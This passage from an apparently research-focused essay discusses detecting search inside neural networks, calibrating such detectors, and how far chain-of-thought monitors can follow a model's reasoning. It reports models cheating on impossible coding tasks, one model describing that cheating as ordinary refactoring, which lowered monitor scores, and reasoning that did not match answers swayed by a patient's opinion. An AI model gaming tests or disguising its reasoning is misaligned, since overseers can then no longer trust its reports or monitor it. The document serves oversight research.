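The small networks that researchers have traced work in different ways. One graph network merges sets of reachable vertices, Brinkmann and colleagues' network works back from the goal, and the Sokoban network extends paths from both ends. Someone who had studied only one would have made wrong predictions about the other two, even though all three are tiny compared with a language model.

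The alignment researchers who doubt that search and heuristics can be cleanly separated expect large models to be even messier, with fragments of search mixed with many heuristics. They predict that a language model will use different circuits to suggest moves in chess and in Go, even though one tree-search algorithm could handle both games. If they are right, knowing what search looks like on one task would do little to help researchers recognise it on another, even within the same model. Some evidence for this view comes from Leela, where different attention heads matter in different types of chess puzzle.

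Small models can be useful without resembling large ones. The Sokoban network shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a planner, which refutes the claim that such training can only produce heuristics. We can't infer from this one example how often training produces planners, or whether it has produced one in any given language model.

Small models also serve as test cases, because researchers can find out how they work and then check whether a method that takes less effort gives the same answer. One reader accepted that findings about search wouldn't transfer directly to large models, but still thought researchers should start with simple models because nobody yet knew how to study complicated ones.

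Jenner considered the chess results scientifically interesting but only mildly useful for AI safety. He had expected that finding evidence of search would require understanding the network, but his team found evidence of look-ahead fairly easily and still understood little about how Leela works. He doubted that a vague, high-level understanding of a network would be of much direct use for safety.

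His other reason was that Leela probably lacks the kind of search that safety researchers worry about most, a general procedure whose explicit goal could be swapped for another. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines of play. But he expects any such search to be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics, and to be possible without the network explicitly representing winning. In that case, the chess results would show that look-ahead can arise in training, but not that a mesa-optimiser can.

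Jenner was more hopeful about one of the project's techniques, discarding every puzzle that a much weaker network could solve. Researchers could do the same with language models by keeping only the prompts that a large model gets right and a small one gets wrong. The large model must have something the small one lacks to get those prompts right, but that could be a better heuristic rather than search.

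### From a detector that works on small models to one that works on large ones

Researchers calibrate a detector by counting its mistakes on control networks, some that search and some that don't. The error rates apply to the target model only if the controls are similar enough to it.

Even if the detector's error rates carry over to large models, its positive results may be less reliable there because search may be rarer. Suppose the detector catches 90% of real searches and wrongly flags 5% of cases without search. In a collection of small networks where half of them search, about 95% of its positive results are correct. But suppose a large model searches on only 1% of prompts. Among 10,000 prompts, the detector flags 90 of the 100 with search and 495 of the 9,900 without, so only about 15% of its positive results are correct.

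The error rates can also change for a seemingly minor reason. To find out how their small transformer solved star graphs, Xu and colleagues measured how much of its attention to the graph's edges went to the arm containing the goal. A network that spreads its attention evenly over $k$ arms scores $1/k$. The measure worked on graphs with three or more arms, where networks that failed scored close to $1/k$ and those that succeeded scored well above it.

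With two arms, the score was close to one half whether the network succeeded or failed. Xu and colleagues suggest that the successful network followed one arm forward and, if it didn't reach the goal, chose the other by elimination, but nobody has confirmed this. Going from three arms to two was enough to make the measure miss a network that solved the task, even though the network's size didn't change.

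Calibration is harder in large models partly because researchers often don't know what the model would have to represent. On a graph, they can label every future vertex and train a probe to find it. But if a user asks a language model to plan a negotiation, nobody has a list of the situations it might represent. Jenner's team had this problem even with the chess network Leela. They first considered probing for future board positions, but Leela might represent only the most likely one, or a different one for each possible move, and a probe designed for one case could miss the other.

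Large models may also spread a plan across many places. The Sokoban network stores the plan for each square in activations tied to that square. A language model has no such mapping and could divide a plan among many tokens and layers. Changing one part might do very little even if the model relies on the whole plan. In Gemma-3-27B, for example, researchers had to patch five attention heads at once to change the rhyme.

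Large models may also mix strategies, for example by searching on some prompts and using heuristics on others, or by doing both on the same prompt. A detector calibrated only on networks that always search or never search may give misleading results on such models. Researchers could test this by training one small network on a set of graphs, half of which have a visible mark on the correct first step. If the network learned to use the mark when it was present and to search when it was absent, they could check whether the detector distinguishes the two cases.

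### Search in written reasoning and through tools

Even if researchers knew exactly how far a language model could search in one forward pass, they wouldn't know how far the whole system could search, because the model can also write out partial results and read them back, or write and run a breadth-first search program.

Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers in the Dark*, divide problem solving into proposing possible next steps, choosing which one to pursue and evaluating how promising it is. Different systems assign these jobs differently:

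| System | Proposes steps | Chooses a step | Evaluates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | Model | Model | Model |
| Language model with a search program | Model | Program | Model |
| Kim and colleagues' experiments | Environment | Model | Environment |

In these experiments, the model explores a hidden tree. Each time it visits a state, the environment reveals that state's successors and gives a noisy estimate of the reward that random moves from there would earn. The model then chooses which state to visit next from all those revealed but not yet visited. The full record of this exploration stays in the model's input.

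The seven-vertex graph shows how little each forward pass has to do. If we ignore noise and the goal, vertex 4, gives a reward of 1, the start has a value of 0.5, because random moves from it reach the goal half the time. The model visits vertex 5, which turns out to have a value of 0 and lead to 6. It can now visit 2, whose parent has a value of 0.5, or 6, whose parent has a value of 0. A rule that always picks the vertex whose parent has the higher value chooses 2, which has a value of 1, and then goes on to 3 and 4. The system has explored a wrong branch, abandoned it and found the goal, yet each forward pass only compared values already in the record.

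Kim and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out several search strategies this way, though it needs more width as the number of visits and branches grows, because the record gets longer. They also trained small transformers from scratch to imitate these strategies, and these had some success on trees deeper than those in training.

Existing language models did worse. On binary trees six levels deep, with eight goals and 126 states besides the root, Qwen3-8B did about as well as choosing an unvisited state at random. With its written reasoning turned on, it did worse than random. Fine-tuning on examples of search improved it considerably. So a model may search poorly even when the record removes the need for a deep forward pass, and training can improve its search without adding layers.

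Whether researchers can see a search of this kind depends on where the intermediate steps take place. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring how much serial computation a model can do out of sight by the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary language model, every written token counts as a readable point. The paper's upper limit for Google's Gemma 3 is 4,490 operations for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so the limit rises only 2.6-fold while the number of parameters rises 27-fold.

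A model's design can affect the length of its hidden chain of computation more than its size does. If a network passes information from token to token through a recurrent layer, the chain can grow in proportion to the length of the text. If the network can also store information that people can't read in a permanent memory, the chain has no fixed limit. These limits describe what an architecture allows, and a trained model may use much less. They also assume that people can understand the written tokens, because text that doesn't reflect the computation doesn't break the hidden chain into readable parts.

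Xin tested whether models depend on what they write. In the box-swapping task, models wrote the full arrangement after every swap, and Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one. Suppose the boxes hold B, A, C, D, and Xin changes the text to A, B, C, D. If the next step swaps the first two boxes, a model that relies on the text will write B, A, C, D. A model that has kept track of the boxes internally could write the correct arrangement, A, B, C, D.

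The smallest Qwen3 models followed the altered text in their final answer less than 20% of the time, and the largest did so at least 97% of the time, partly because small models often lost track of the boxes altogether. But when Xin considered only problems where a model's own steps had been right before the alteration, reliance on the text still tended to rise with size among the models that could do the task. Earlier work had found that larger models depend less on their written steps in many ordinary tasks. The results probably differ because the box task requires writing, since none of these models could track four swaps without it.

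According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models without reasoning in text. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can do this way may have grown about tenfold. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

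OpenAI also tested how much Astra's chain of thought reveals when nobody encourages it to hide anything. A second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The score depends on how often the monitor detects the behavior when it occurred and how often it correctly reports that it didn't. At most lengths of reasoning, monitors scored lower with Astra's chain of thought than with GPT-5.6 Sol's.

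Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. On several tasks, the gap largely closed when Astra's reasoning was longer. On one set of health questions it didn't, because Astra's answers shifted with a patient's opinion while its chain of thought gave seemingly unrelated reasons. But monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final answers did better than they had with Sol.

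These tests also show that a detector's calibration can change from one model to the next. On impossible coding tasks, models sometimes cheated to pass. OpenAI found that Sol tended to describe this openly as getting around a restriction, while Astra often described it as ordinary reorganisation of the code. When the reasoning was short, the monitor did worse on Astra, mostly because of its threshold for flagging text as suspicious. This monitor was looking for cheating, but a search detector that reads written reasoning could have the same problem.

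OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside text about something else, so tasks that Astra can't do without writing out its reasoning should still leave evidence. It is unclear how many dangerous tasks require this writing, and the number may be shrinking. Developers are also hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests of whether written reasoning matches the computation behind it.

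A change of architecture could shrink that group further. OpenAI's reported use of looped transformers in Astra alarmed several safety experts, according to Fortune (2026). They worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't itself suppress written reasoning. It adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and a larger model could also need fewer written steps. The measure proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues would let developers compare looped models with larger ones, since running every layer twice roughly doubles the limit.

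### A small-model study whose negative result would count

Xu and colleagues came close to what such a study needs by fixing the depth, removing the obvious shortcuts and comparing models of very different sizes.

After ordinary training, the small transformer failed on two-armed graphs with a depth of four. This failure is informative because gradually removing written steps had shown that the model had the capacity for a depth of six. Its failures on graphs with more arms are less informative, because they could come from a lack of capacity.

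A study of search would need graphs where several edges lead into each vertex, so that working back from the goal also involves choices. It could be set up as follows:

1. Use networks with 4, 8 and 16 layers, each at three widths, so that depth and width vary separately.
2. Keep the problems within reach of the smallest network. If one layer reads the edges and each later layer follows one, four layers allow three lookups, enough to find the first step of a four-edge path. Extra branches may need more width, so the researchers should confirm this limit by training.
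3. Give right and wrong branches the same lengths and numbers of edges, and repeat each graph with different goals. Then train a simple classifier on features such as degree and edge order. If it beats guessing, the graphs still contain a shortcut.
4. Train some networks on a single depth and others on a mixture, since a network may fail on a single depth only because it never saw an easier example.
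5. For each size, produce a positive control by teaching a network of the same shape to search, for instance by removing written steps gradually. It has to solve the problems in one forward pass, and the detector has to find its search.
6. Train another network of each size on graphs with a deliberate shortcut, and check that the detector doesn't report search there.

The study also needs enough training runs. If a fraction $p$ of runs would learn to search, the chance that $n$ runs all fail is

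$$(1-p)^n.$$

With 14 runs, a true success rate of 20% would produce no successes about 4% of the time. Thirty failures in a row would be good evidence that the rate is below about 10%.

The controls and the pattern across sizes then determine what researchers can conclude:

| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The positive control can't solve the problems | The network may lack capacity, so its failure to search is uninformative |
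| The detector misses the positive control's search | The detector isn't good enough to support a negative result |
| Search becomes more common with more layers | A negative result for shallow networks doesn't carry over to deeper ones |
| Search becomes more common with greater width | A shortage of room may have prevented it in narrow networks |
| No size searches, although all the controls work | The training data or method is the likely obstacle, and somewhat larger networks trained the same way will probably fail too |

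Even the last result wouldn't settle the question for language models, which may have learned useful lookups from other text before they see a graph. Researchers could fine-tune pretrained models of several sizes on the same graphs and repeat the controls. If those models didn't search either, researchers would have much better grounds for expecting that a larger model with similar training and architecture wouldn't search.
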